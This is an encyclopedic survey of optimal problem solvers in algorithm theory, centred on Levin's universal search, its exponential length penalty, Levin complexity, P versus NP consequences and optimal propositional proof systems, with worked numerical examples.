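# Optimal problem solvers in algorithm theory: programs designed to solve hard problems as fast as possible

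## What it means to solve a problem as fast as possible

In algorithm theory, an optimal problem solver is a single program that solves every problem in some broad class almost as fast as the best program for that particular problem. Programmers usually get speed by studying one problem, such as factoring or timetabling, and exploiting its special features. An optimal problem solver starts without that knowledge and has to find a good method while it runs. Researchers study how much longer this takes than using the best method from the start. The designs in this line of work are Levin's universal search of 1973, Hutter search, AIXI-tl, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) and the Gödel machine, followed more recently by searches guided by a learned model and coding agents that rewrite themselves.

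Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, put the aim as a question: could a general solver tackle any unseen task nearly as efficiently as the best solver for that task? They remark that this sounds too good to be true. The answer is nevertheless yes, with a catch. Let $A$ be the best solver for the task, $\ell(A)$ its length in bits and $T_A(x)$ its running time on input $x$. Then a universal solver exists whose time satisfies

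$$T_U(x) \le 2^{\ell(A)}\, T_A(x).$$

The factor $2^{\ell(A)}$ is the same for every input, but it is about $10^{30}$ even for a solver 100 bits long. Much of the later work is on shrinking this factor or exchanging it for some other overhead.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

The basic case is the inversion problem, which is to find some $y$ with $g(y) = x$, given $x$ and a function $g$ that a computer can evaluate quickly. In factoring, the standard example, $g$ multiplies two prime numbers. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a minute with a pencil, but recovering the two primes from 8,051 takes a good deal of trial and error. With numbers hundreds of digits long, factoring is so much harder than multiplying that many cryptographic schemes rely on the difference.

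Computing $g(y)$ for every possible $y$ until one fits always works, but the running time doubles with each extra bit in the answer. The computer scientist Leonid Levin writes in his course notes, *Fundamentals of Computing*, that no known method provably does much better in the worst case for all inversion problems. Nobody has proved that even one of these problems takes more time than evaluating $g$.

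Many search problems can be written as inversion problems. Finding a proof is one, because a program can check a proof line by line. Writing code that passes a given set of unit tests is another. Levin's notes show how to rewrite other search problems in this form. Suppose the task is to find a round trip through a network $G$ that visits every node once. Define $g(G, C)$ to be $G$ followed by zeros if $C$ is such a trip, and all zeros if it isn't. Inverting $g$ at "$G$ followed by zeros" then gives the trip. The same method works for any problem with a fast checker, which is why Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, treats a problem as its checking procedure, a program that takes a candidate solution and outputs 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

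The time to solve a problem includes the time to check the proposed answer. Hutter (2007) observes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a solver trying out arbitrary programs will run some that never halt and some that just print "Hello World". Such a solver therefore has to test any output it gets. Leaving out the test also makes comparisons of speed meaningless. A program that prints "83 and 97" without any calculation looks unbeatable at factoring 8,051, but until someone multiplies the two numbers, it is no better than a program that prints "71 and 113". Levin (2022) lists the omission of this final test in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* among the careless definitions of time that allow fake speed-ups.

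Counting verification time also limits what such a search can do. If checking an answer takes as long as computing it, guessing saves little time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives matrix multiplication as an example, since he knew of no check faster than the fastest multiplication algorithm.

### Programs as strings of bits

To search among programs, a solver needs a uniform way of writing them down and running them, which a universal machine provides. It takes a description of another machine followed by an input $x$, and computes whatever that machine would compute from $x$. Every ordinary computer works this way. The first computers had to be rewired to change their function, until John von Neumann suggested using Alan Turing's universal algorithm instead. In the construction that Levin describes, the universal machine takes time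 $c^2$ to simulate each step of a machine whose description has length $c$. This slowdown is tolerable because it does not grow with $x$.

A program $p$ is a string of bits of length $l(p)$. The theory usually requires that no program be the beginning of another. A set of strings with this property is called a prefix-free code. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form one, and a machine reading any of them from left to right can detect when it has reached the end. If 11 were added to the set, the machine could not determine whether to stop after reading two 1s.

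What the restriction buys is the Kraft inequality,

$$\sum_p 2^{-l(p)} \le 1.$$

To see why, suppose we generate bits by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program $p$ is $2^{-l(p)}$. The same sequence of tosses can't begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other, which the restriction forbids. The chances therefore add up to at most 1. For the four strings above, the sum is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1$. Without the restriction, the sum over all strings diverges, because the strings of each length contribute 1.

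The numbers $2^{-l(p)}$ can therefore serve both as probabilities and as fractions of a computer's time. A searcher's prior, or bias, $P$ assigns each program a probability before the search starts. Setting $P(p) = 2^{-l(p)}$ favours short programs, but a designer with some knowledge of the problem can choose another prior.

A related notion is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, the length of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine. It is low for "01" repeated a million times and close to the string's own length for most sequences of coin tosses. Switching to another universal machine changes it by at most a constant, and no program can compute it for all strings.

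### Running programs side by side

The smallest example of an optimal solver, which Hutter uses to introduce universal search, has only two algorithms, $A$ and $B$, and nobody knows which is faster on the given input. The solver alternates between them, one step at a time, and stops as soon as either produces a correct answer. Each runs at half speed, so the total time is at most twice that of the faster one (ignoring a little overhead for switching).

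Suppose $A$ needs 40 seconds on one input and three hours on another, while for $B$ the times are reversed. Either algorithm alone takes three hours and 40 seconds to do both. The combination takes 80 seconds on each input, or 160 seconds in total. It is slower than the better algorithm on each input, but faster than either algorithm over both inputs, and nobody has to predict which algorithm will suit which input.

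Schmidhuber gives a realistic example from planning software, whose designers often have to choose between depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which extends all lines together. Breadth-first search is often preferable but needs far more storage, and it can slow down by a factor of 10,000 or more once the data no longer fits in fast memory. Running both avoids this risk and takes only twice as long as running the faster one alone. He suspects that people were doing this long before 1973.

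With ten algorithms and equal shares of the time, the slowdown factor becomes ten. With infinitely many, the shares must be unequal, because equal shares would all have to be zero. The blog post *Universal Search* (Computational Complexity, 2003) describes the simplest scheme, again for factoring. It lists all programs and gives half of the time to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, until some program outputs a factor. If the fastest factoring program is number $i$ on the list, the procedure takes at most about $2^i$ times as long as that program would alone.

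If each program in a list gets half the time of the one before it, program number one million gets a share of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A reasonable prefix-free code can describe the same program in about 40 bits, so a share of $2^{-l(p)}$, where $l(p)$ is the program's length in bits, gives it $2^{-40}$, roughly one trillionth. That is still a terrible slowdown, but a vastly smaller one. Levin's universal search divides its time by program length in this way, and the Kraft inequality ensures that the shares never add up to more than the whole. Levin stresses that each wasted bit in the program still doubles the time.

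### What the constants hide

Statements about running time nearly always use O() notation. The statement $f(n) = O(g(n))$ means that the ratio $f(n)/g(n)$ stays below some fixed bound for all input sizes $n$. Both $3n^2 + 500$ and $10^{42} n^2$ are therefore $O(n^2)$. The notation can mislead because it ignores constant factors, however large. Hutter warns that even $10^{42} = O(1)$ is a correct statement.

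Two kinds of constant disappear inside it. If the best program takes time $t(x)$, a typical guarantee for a general solver has the form

$$\text{time}(x) \le c \cdot t(x) + d,$$

where $c$ is a multiplicative constant and $d$ an additive one. They behave quite differently. Take $c = 1{,}000$ and $d = 0$. A job that the best program finishes in one second now takes up to 17 minutes, and one that takes the best program a million seconds (about twelve days) can take almost 32 years. Now take $c = 5$ and let $d$ be a million seconds. The one-second job can take twelve days, which is absurd, but the twelve-day job takes at most about ten weeks. An additive constant matters less and less as problems get harder, while a multiplicative constant never goes away.

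Schmidhuber therefore thinks additive constants are generally preferable, but he adds that either kind can make a method useless in practice. He quotes Levin's joke that "only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite." Even a small constant factor can matter, since the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race is only a constant factor slower than the winner.

The theory ignores constant factors partly because it has no sharper definition of time. Levin notes that a machine can be redesigned so that each symbol on its tape stands for several old ones, and it will then produce the same results in a fraction of the steps. A factor of 2 may therefore reflect the machine more than the algorithm. This justifies ignoring small factors, but not a factor as large as $2^{500}$.

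Some problems, however, have no best program to compare with. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some yes-or-no problems, any program that takes time $t$ can be replaced by one that takes only about $\log t$, which can itself be replaced by a faster one, and so on. Inversion problems do not have this difficulty. Levin points out, for example, that one algorithm for colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that neighbours differ is at most a constant factor slower than any other, even on a hand-picked subset of networks.

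### Three meanings of "optimal"

Most theorems in the field establish that last property, which is usually called asymptotic optimality. An asymptotically optimal solver is as fast as the best program, ignoring constants that do not depend on the input. These constants may depend on the program the solver is compared with, as $2^{\ell(A)}$ does. Asymptotic optimality guarantees a lot about very large inputs but little about inputs that arise in practice, since a solver could do nothing for its first $10^{42}$ steps and still be asymptotically optimal.

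Bias-optimality rules out that sort of waste. The idea is that no candidate should get more time than it deserves, meaning its prior probability times the total search time. In Schmidhuber's definition, $P(p \mid r)$ is the prior probability of candidate $p$ for task $r$, and $t$ is the time it takes to create, run and test $p$ on that task. A searcher is $n$-bias-optimal if, for every total search time $T$, it solves $r$ within $T$ whenever some solver $p$ satisfies

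$$t \le \frac{P(p \mid r)\, T}{n}.$$

A searcher with $n = 1$ is called bias-optimal. Equivalently, the condition guarantees that the search ends within $n \cdot t / P(p \mid r)$. Suppose the right program has prior probability 1/1000 and needs one second, and the searcher is 8-bias-optimal (Schmidhuber mentions 8 as a small and practically acceptable value). Then the search takes at most $8 \times 1 \times 1000 = 8{,}000$ seconds, a little over two hours. A searcher with $n = 1$ would need at most 1,000 seconds. No searcher can guarantee a shorter time from the prior alone, because if there are a thousand equally likely candidates and each takes a second to try, the right one may be the last one tried.

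The two-algorithm example fits the same formula. Each algorithm has prior probability 1/2, so with $n = 1$ the bound is $2t$.

Bias-optimality makes the constants explicit, so anyone can compute the bound for a given program before the search starts. But the bound depends heavily on the prior. If the right program has probability $2^{-100}$, even a perfectly bias-optimal search for it would take hopelessly long. The search would still meet the definition, which measures how well a search uses its bias and not whether the bias is good.

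In the remaining sense of the word, a machine is optimal if it gets the highest score on a utility function, with no comparison to a best program. The function measures how well the machine does and can include a penalty for computing time. Achille and Soatto use a score of this kind, a net reward that takes time into account. Suppose a solution is worth \$500 and computing costs ten cents a second. An 8,000-second search then costs \$800, so it is better not to start, even if the search is bias-optimal and sure to succeed. For someone to whom the answer is worth \$5,000, the same search is worth running. Achille and Soatto conclude that nobody can fix the right balance of time and accuracy in advance, since it varies with the task, the environment and the user. They also argue that without a penalty for time, brute force does as well as any other method, and a solver has no reason to learn.

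A utility function can also handle tasks where answers are better or worse and no checker outputs a final 1 to mark the problem as solved. The solver then has to determine whether further search is worth the resources it would use. This utility-based sense of "optimal" is the one that applies to the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its utility.

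## Levin's universal search

Levin published the oldest of these designs as a single sentence in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). The two-page paper is about problems that people could solve only by trying every possibility, an approach Russian mathematicians called *perebor*. Most of it concerns six examples, such as finding a small formula that reproduces a table of truth values, or finding a copy of one network inside another. Levin states in Theorem 1 that if any search problem with quickly checkable answers is hard, these six are hard too. Computer scientists now call such problems NP-complete, and Stephen Cook discovered them independently in the West.

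In Theorem 2, Levin claims that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is at most a constant factor times that of any other algorithm for the problem, plus a term polynomial in the length of the input. He gave neither a proof nor a description of the algorithm. The blog post *Levin’s Great Discoveries* (2011) says the paper contains many beautiful ideas but "not a single proof".

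Few readers noticed Levin's algorithm. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, blames the excitement over NP-complete problems and the lack of a description of the algorithm. He and his colleagues in Novosibirsk heard Levin lecture in 1972 but never learned how the algorithm worked, so Vladimir Sazonov published one of his own in 1980. *The Levin Translation* (2024) is a version of Levin's paper with proofs added by the language model Claude, which also translated the Russian text. Claude was asked for the proofs for fun and labelled them as educated guesses.

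In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov, Levin's supervisor, used a universal machine to define the complexity of a string. Levin noticed that the same idea yields an optimal search algorithm. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, a page of recollections on his website, Levin writes that Kolmogorov found this result too abstract and too straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov was more interested in proving that particular problems are hard. Sergei Yablonsky had claimed such a proof in 1959, but Kolmogorov rejected it because the argument covered only one type of algorithm. Levin adds, in Kolmogorov's defense, that finding specific bounds looked less hopeless then than it does now.

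Levin's remark that all search problems reduce to a single tiling puzzle did impress Kolmogorov. Levin wanted to hold this result back until he could show the same for a popular problem such as graph isomorphism, and he spent years trying. Then he got into trouble with the Soviet authorities and feared that they would soon stop him from publishing. So the two men agreed that Kolmogorov would support publication of the optimal algorithm and Levin would include the reductions. The journal received the paper on 7 June 1972.

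### The search in phases

Given an input $x$, universal search goes through phases $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. In phase $i$ it runs every program of length $l \le i$ on $x$ from the start, for up to $2^{i-l}$ steps, including the steps needed to test any output. The search stops at the first output that passes the test.

Each phase doubles the allowance of every program already in the running and admits programs one bit longer. Take a toy language whose only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, the prefix-free code from the previous section. The programs then get the following numbers of steps:

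| Phase | 0 | 10 | 110 | 111 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

Suppose that only 110 solves the problem, and that it needs four steps including the test. Its allowance reaches four in phase 5. The earlier phases take at most 28 steps. In phase 5, the search runs program 0 for 16 steps and program 10 for eight, then 110 succeeds after four, for a total of at most 56 steps.

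To derive the general bound, let $p$ be any program of length $l$ that solves the problem on input $x$ in $t$ steps, including the steps needed to test the solution.

1. In phase $i$, program $p$ gets $2^{i-l}$ steps. This is enough as soon as $i - l \ge \log_2 t$, so $p$ succeeds no later than phase $k = l + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

2. Phase $i$ costs at most
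$$\sum_{q:\, l(q) \le i} 2^{\,i-l(q)} = 2^i \sum_{q:\, l(q) \le i} 2^{-l(q)} \le 2^i$$
steps, by the Kraft inequality.

3. All phases up to $k$ together therefore cost at most $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^k$, which is less than $2^{k+1}$.

4. Rounding up adds less than 1 to $\log_2 t$, so $2^{k+1} < 2^{l+2}\, t$.

So the search finds a correct answer in fewer than $2^{l+2} \cdot t$ steps. In the toy example, this bound is $2^5 \times 4 = 128$, a little over twice the number of steps the search actually takes.

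For a more realistic case, let the solver need $t = 1{,}000$ steps, so that $\lceil \log_2 t \rceil = 10$. If the solver is 20 bits long, the search succeeds by phase 30 and takes at most $2^{31}$, or about $2 \cdot 10^9$, steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second is done in two seconds. If the solver is 100 bits long, the search may go on to phase 110, and the total rises to $2^{111}$, about $2.6 \cdot 10^{33}$ steps. The same computer would need some 80 million billion years, for a job that the solver alone finishes in a millionth of a second. (The formula $2^{l+2} \cdot t$ gives about twice these totals, because it allows for the worst case of rounding.)

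The bound holds for every solver, so the tightest bound comes from the solver with the smallest product $2^l \cdot t$, which may not be the fastest. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps has a product of about $10^{12}$, while a 50-bit program that takes ten steps has a product of about $10^{16}$. The search will probably stop before it runs the 50-bit program.

Restarting every program in each phase adds only modest overhead because the limits double, so all the earlier phases together have a smaller budget than the current one. Another version runs all programs in parallel, giving each a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the time, and Hutter gives its bound as $2^l \cdot t$. This version is up to four times faster but has to keep the state of every unfinished program in memory. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues describe both versions in *Frontier Search* and confirm that restarting is worse only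 by a constant factor.

The derivation counts only the steps of the simulated programs, not the time spent simulating them and switching between them. The constant-factor guarantee therefore assumes that this overhead per simulated step does not grow with the input. Levin stated Theorem 2 for Kolmogorov–Uspensky machines, whose memory is a network of linked cells that changes during the computation. Kolmogorov had designed the model because Turing machines, whose memory cells are arranged in a line, seemed too restricted for meaningful statements about how fast a computation can be.

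### Two schedules, SIMPLE and SEARCH

In their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi call the phased procedure SEARCH and compare it with a variant called SIMPLE. SIMPLE, the halving scheme from the previous section, runs the numbered programs one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. If program $k$ finds and tests an answer in $t$ steps, SIMPLE needs at most $2^k t + 2^{k-1}$ steps.

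SEARCH looks far better than SIMPLE because it allocates time according to program length. If program number $k$ has a code of about $2 \log_2 k$ bits, the slowdown factor falls from $2^k$ to roughly $k^2$. Li and Vitányi suggested that SIMPLE therefore has worse asymptotic behaviour as $k$ grows.

Hutter points out that the speeds of SIMPLE and SEARCH differ only by a constant factor. SEARCH is itself a program, so it has some number $s$ on SIMPLE's list. SIMPLE spends one step in every $2^s$ on SEARCH and stops when SEARCH finds an answer, so it is at most $2^s$ times slower than SEARCH. The number $s$ depends neither on the input nor on $k$.

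The same argument applies to any pair of universal searches, since each appears somewhere on the other's list. But if SEARCH is number 500, the constant is $2^{500}$. Hutter recommends SEARCH for practical use. Asymptotic optimality doesn't distinguish SEARCH from SIMPLE, so it is a weak guide to which program to run.

### If P equals NP, the program already exists

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program decides in polynomial time, meaning in at most $n^c$ steps for inputs of length $n$, where $c$ is fixed. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Nearly everyone believes that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

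If P = NP, some program decides SAT in polynomial time, and it is easy to turn it into one that finds a solution. The new program tests whether the formula can be true with the first variable set to true. It keeps that setting if so, sets the variable to false if not, and moves on to the next, so a formula with 200 variables takes about 200 tests. If this polynomial-time solver has length $l$, universal search takes at most $2^{l+2}$ times as long as running the solver and checking its solution. Since $2^{l+2}$ doesn't depend on the formula, universal search also runs in polynomial time on every formula that has a solution.

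If P = NP, Levin's universal search already solves every NP search problem in polynomial time. Programmers can write it down today without knowing the fast solver or even that one exists. They lack only a proof that the algorithm is fast.

*On Optimal Inverters* credits Yuri Gurevich with the observation, sometimes attributed to Levin, that if an optimal search for SAT does not run in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas, then P ≠ NP. This reduces P versus NP, a question about all possible programs, to the running time of a single program. But that program runs all the others, so analysing its running time is no easier than answering the original question. Trakhtenbrot writes that its precise complexity "remains unknown".

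The search never stops on a formula with no solution, so it doesn't answer yes-or-no questions by itself. Even when its running time is polynomial, the search can be too slow to use. If the shortest polynomial-time solver for SAT is 10,000 bits long, which is small for modern software, the guarantee allows a slowdown factor with more than 3,000 digits.

### Levin complexity

Phase numbers measure how hard an answer is to find. A program of length $l$ that runs for $t$ steps finishes in phase $l + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil$, and Levin turned this sum into a measure of the complexity of a string. The Levin complexity of $x$ is

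$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,[\,l(p) + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(p)\,],$$

where the minimum is over all programs $p$ that print $x$. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the program, whereas Levin complexity also charges for its running time. The conditional version $Kt(y \mid x)$ allows the program to read $x$ before it prints $y$.

Some definitions, such as the one in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), round the logarithm up. If the running time also includes the test, the search finds a solution $y$ in exactly phase $Kt(y \mid x)$. Levin calls the algorithm the Optimal Inverter and describes it as going through candidate solutions in order of increasing $Kt(y \mid x)$, reaching all those of complexity up to $k$ in about $2^k$ time.

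This order differs greatly from the order of length. Suppose one candidate solution is a million bits long, but a 50-bit program prints it and passes the test within $2^{25}$ steps. Its complexity is at most $50 + 25 = 75$. Another candidate is only 100 bits long but has no pattern, so no program much shorter than 100 bits prints it. The search takes more than $2^{25}$ times as long to reach this candidate as the million-bit one. Levin notes that, similarly, a short mathematical proof may be much harder to find than a long one.

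Soviet researchers had argued for two decades about whether anyone could eliminate perebor, or brute-force search. Trakhtenbrot sees Levin's theorem as rehabilitating brute force, since it makes an exhaustive search through all strings optimal, as long as the search takes them in the right order. Whether this optimal search is ever fast for the interesting problems depends on P versus NP.

Levin also sees $Kt$ as a way to measure the difficulty of a single problem instance $x$, by taking the smallest value of $Kt(y \mid x)$ over all solutions $y$. Complexity theory usually assigns difficulty to a whole family of problems, such as finding short proofs of theorems. With this measure, one can ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in particular, which is closer to what a mathematician wants to know. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the value is meaningful only up to an additive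 constant.

The formula also treats one extra bit of program length as equivalent to a doubling of the running time. Sun and colleagues observe that this isn't always the right trade-off. Someone who wants the most compact description of a file cares mainly about length, while someone who will run the resulting program every day cares mainly about speed. Their Frontier Search lets users choose from a wide range of criteria, and it always executes the next program step that ranks best under the chosen criterion. Some criteria lose the constant-factor guarantee. With one that strongly favours fast programs, the search time grows at least as fast as the square of the solver's running time.

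### How hard it is to compute

No program computes Kolmogorov complexity for all strings. If one did, a short program could use it to go through all strings and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would be a description of the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Oliveira (2019), in *Randomness and Intractability in Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that this argument fails when running time counts toward complexity. The short program may have to examine around $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings to find one that qualifies, and the logarithm of that time adds about a million to the Levin complexity of the result. The contradiction disappears, and $Kt$ is in fact computable. A string of $n$ bits has complexity at most a little over $n$, because a program can contain the string and print it. Running universal search up to the corresponding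 phase therefore finds the exact value in time exponential in $n$.

Whether $Kt(x)$ can be computed in polynomial time is still an open problem. Researchers usually study the yes-or-no version, MKtP, which is to decide whether $Kt(x)$ is at most a given number $s$. The obvious certificate would be a short program that prints $x$, but checking it can take exponential time because the program may run for exponentially many steps. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) still lists proving that MKtP lies outside P as a longstanding open problem.

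Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, finds it odd that the proof is missing. For P versus NP, general theorems known as barriers show why whole families of proof techniques must fail, but the known barriers don't apply here. The paper's May 2024 announcement gives the unconditional result that no algorithm decides MKtP in linear time. This is real progress, but the bound is still far below the exponential time that the best known method takes.

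Researchers have proved much stronger results for a variant of the measure, nondeterministic Levin complexity ($nKt$), in which the program may make guesses while it runs, as in the definition of NP. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2025) proved unconditional lower bounds on the difficulty of recognising strings with high $nKt$ in *Synergies Between Complexity Theory and Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity*. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* proves that deciding whether $nKt(x) \le s$ takes exponential time, without assuming P ≠ NP or anything else unproved. This result doesn't settle the question for $Kt$ itself, because allowing guesses changes which strings have short descriptions.

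The similar symbol $K^t$ denotes a different measure, in which the time limit $t$ is fixed beforehand, usually as a polynomial in the length of the string, and only the length of the program counts. One can quickly check whether a short program prints the string within that limit, so finding such a program is an ordinary inversion problem. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *On Black-Box Meta Complexity and Function Inversion*, show that finding one is also as hard as inversion in general if the solver can only run the universal machine and not inspect its workings. Under that restriction, deciding whether an $n$-bit string has close to the maximum complexity requires circuits of size about $2^{n/2}$.

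Levin recalls that Kolmogorov proposed the search for short, fast programs as the best candidate for a proof that search problems are exponentially hard. Kolmogorov thought tiling too general and factoring too narrow. Levin still agrees with him. But no one has proved that computing $K^t$ is even NP-hard, and *Hardness of Computing Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2025) describes whether it is as a longstanding open problem.

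### Why long solvers cost so much

The obvious objection to universal search is the factor $2^l$. Trevisan (2010) remarks in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that the search may be extremely slow on instances that a ten-byte program solves quickly. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so if the program takes 1,000 steps, the search may take $2^{91}$ steps, or nearly 80 billion years at a billion steps a second. Nearly all useful algorithms are longer than ten bytes.

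Trevisan shows that, unless P = NP, no search for SAT can limit the slowdown to a polynomial in the length $l$ of the competing program, such as $l^3$. For a 100-bit solver, a slowdown of $l^3$ would be a factor of a million instead of $10^{30}$. He credits Charles Rackoff with the question of whether a cleverer schedule could achieve this.

Suppose such a search $S$ exists, and take any satisfiable formula $\varphi$ of length $n$. Let $A_\varphi$ be a program that has a solution of $\varphi$ written into its code, prints that solution when given $\varphi$, and uses brute force on any other formula. Its length and its running time on $\varphi$ are both proportional to $n$. By assumption, $S$ is slower than $A_\varphi$ by at most a factor polynomial in $n$ and in the length of $A_\varphi$, so it solves $\varphi$ in polynomial time. Nobody has to find or run $A_\varphi$, because the guarantee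 covers every program that exists. Since $\varphi$ could be any satisfiable formula, $S$ solves them all in polynomial time, and P = NP.

The same reasoning gives no surprising result for Levin's own algorithm. The program $A_\varphi$ is at least as long as the solution stored in it, so for a formula with $n$ variables the factor is at least about $2^n$, and trying every assignment already takes about that long. Up to a penalty for length, a universal search is as fast as every program, including those that merely contain the answer. If that penalty were small, the search would find such answers quickly.

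The proof never uses the brute-force branch, but the branch makes $A_\varphi$ a correct algorithm for every formula. Restricting the competition to programs with a proof of correctness therefore wouldn't help. Hutter's algorithm gets rid of the large factor by searching for such proofs, but Trevisan concludes that, unless P = NP, its additive term can't be polynomial in the lengths of the program and its proof.

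A slowdown of $2^{\sqrt{l}}$, which lies between polynomial and exponential, would not imply P = NP by this argument. It would imply an algorithm for SAT that takes roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, which would itself be a major result. The objection also concerns a worst-case guarantee over all programs, and a searcher may do much better on problems whose solvers are short in its language. Hutter notes that researchers have applied Levin search successfully despite its enormous factor, provided they handled it with care. A solver can also shorten the programs it needs by building on solutions to earlier tasks, as OOPS does.

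### Levin's view of the constants

Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous, though he says it is tempting to assume so because the theorem ignores them. His counterexample is the human brain. It evolved for life in the trees, yet people proved Fermat's Last Theorem and predicted the Higgs boson, and evolution can't have trained their ancestors on such problems. Levin infers that people must have some fairly efficient and fairly universal method of guessing built in.

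This example is at best suggestive evidence about universal search. Fermat's theorem took more than 350 years to prove, and Levin grants that such results are the collective work of many minds, buried in a huge number of papers. A mathematician who starts from a library of earlier results needs to find only a short addition to it, which is much easier than searching from scratch. The brain may also use methods that have little in common with running programs in order of complexity. Still, the example undermines the belief that any general method must be hopelessly slow on new problems.

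If the guessing method resembles universal search, its programming language must be extremely compact, because every extra bit doubles the search time. Levin looks for signs of such a language in people's sense of style. Mathematicians differ somewhat in taste, but they largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, as one would expect if their brains encoded ideas in similar and equally compact ways. He admits that this is "just a feeling".

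Levin also applies the theorem to prediction. Ray Solomonoff, who discovered algorithmic complexity independently of Kolmogorov, proposed predicting data by looking for short programs that reproduce it, giving shorter programs exponentially more weight. Levin thinks researchers have clarified most of the technical difficulties with this proposal, except for the time it takes to find the programs. Finding a short, fast program that prints given data is an inversion problem, so the optimal search applies to it.

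Levin makes his hunch about the constants precise with a question about colouring the nodes of a network with three colours, an NP-complete problem. He asks whether every algorithm for this problem can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, or whether there is a "perfect" algorithm that cannot be sped up tenfold on any such set. His theorem limits the speed-up to some constant but does not establish whether that constant can be as small as ten. He adds that the number ten is arbitrary and that any reasonable constant would do. The question was still open when he put it to a conference of theorists in 2021, nearly fifty years after the paper.

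## Yes-or-no problems and optimal proof systems

Universal search only works if there is an answer to check. Take the formula

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor y),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Setting $y$ to true satisfies both clauses, so the search stops as soon as some program prints an assignment with $y$ true. Now take

$$(x \lor y) \land (x \lor \lnot y) \land (\lnot x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y).$$

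Each of the four possible assignments makes one of these clauses false, so everything the programs print fails the test, and the search runs forever.

A program could try all four assignments and print "unsatisfiable". But universal search can't distinguish this program from one that prints "unsatisfiable" for every formula.

Running an exhaustive check of all assignments alongside the search ensures that the program halts on every formula, but the check is slow. Suppose a formula with 1,000 variables contains the clauses $x$ and $\lnot x$. A simple program could detect the contradiction immediately, but the exhaustive check may go through $2^{1000}$ assignments.

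Universal search can also be needlessly slow on satisfiable formulas if all we want is a "yes". For any whole number $N$ above 1, there is a formula expressing that certain numbers are prime and multiply to $N$. Every such formula is satisfiable, so a program that recognises the form can immediately answer "yes". Universal search has to find a satisfying assignment, which means factoring $N$. *On Optimal Inverters*, a survey by Yijia Chen and Jörg Flum, proves more generally that if some problem outside P has short certificates for both its "yes" and its "no" answers, universal search is not an optimal way of recognising satisfiable formulas.

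The survey also gives a weaker guarantee, due to Oleg Verbitsky. On a satisfiable formula, universal search takes at most polynomially longer than a competing program takes on the worst satisfiable formula of the same length or shorter.

### What counts as a proof

For an unsatisfiable formula, one could check a proof of unsatisfiability. Researchers usually state the problem in terms of tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. This is the same problem, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology. The set of all tautologies is called TAUT.

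Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave the standard definition of a propositional proof system in 1979. Such a system is a function $f$, computable in polynomial time, whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. A string $w$ is a proof of $\varphi$ if $f(w) = \varphi$. The system is therefore sound, meaning that only tautologies have proofs, and complete, meaning that every tautology has one.

Truth tables form one such system. The proof of a formula with $n$ variables is a table showing that the formula is true under all $2^n$ assignments, and the program checks it row by row. The axioms and rules in logic textbooks form another. The formula $p \lor \lnot p \lor q_1 \lor \dots \lor q_{29}$ has a table of over a billion rows, but a textbook proof needs only a few lines.

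To compare systems, let $s_P(\varphi)$ be the length of the shortest proof of $\varphi$ in system $P$. Then $P$ simulates $Q$ if there is a polynomial $p$ such that

$$s_P(\varphi) \le p(s_Q(\varphi))$$

for every tautology $\varphi$. If a polynomial-time program can also translate every $Q$-proof into a $P$-proof of the same formula, $P$ p-simulates $Q$. A system is optimal if it simulates every proof system, and p-optimal if it p-simulates every proof system. Nobody knows whether TAUT has a system of either kind.

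An optimal system would also help researchers compare NP with coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Cook and Reckhow showed that the two classes are equal exactly when some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, and they try to make progress by proving that stronger and stronger proof systems need long proofs for some tautologies. If they had an optimal system, proving this for that system alone would be enough to show that the classes differ.

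Two proof systems are easy to combine, since the first bit of a proof can indicate which system to use. Combining all of them is harder because, as Hirsch and Itsykson (2009) point out in *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity*, nobody knows an efficient way to list all sound and complete systems. Universal search can run bad programs safely because it tests their answers, but a combined proof system that included even one unsound program would prove formulas that aren't tautologies.

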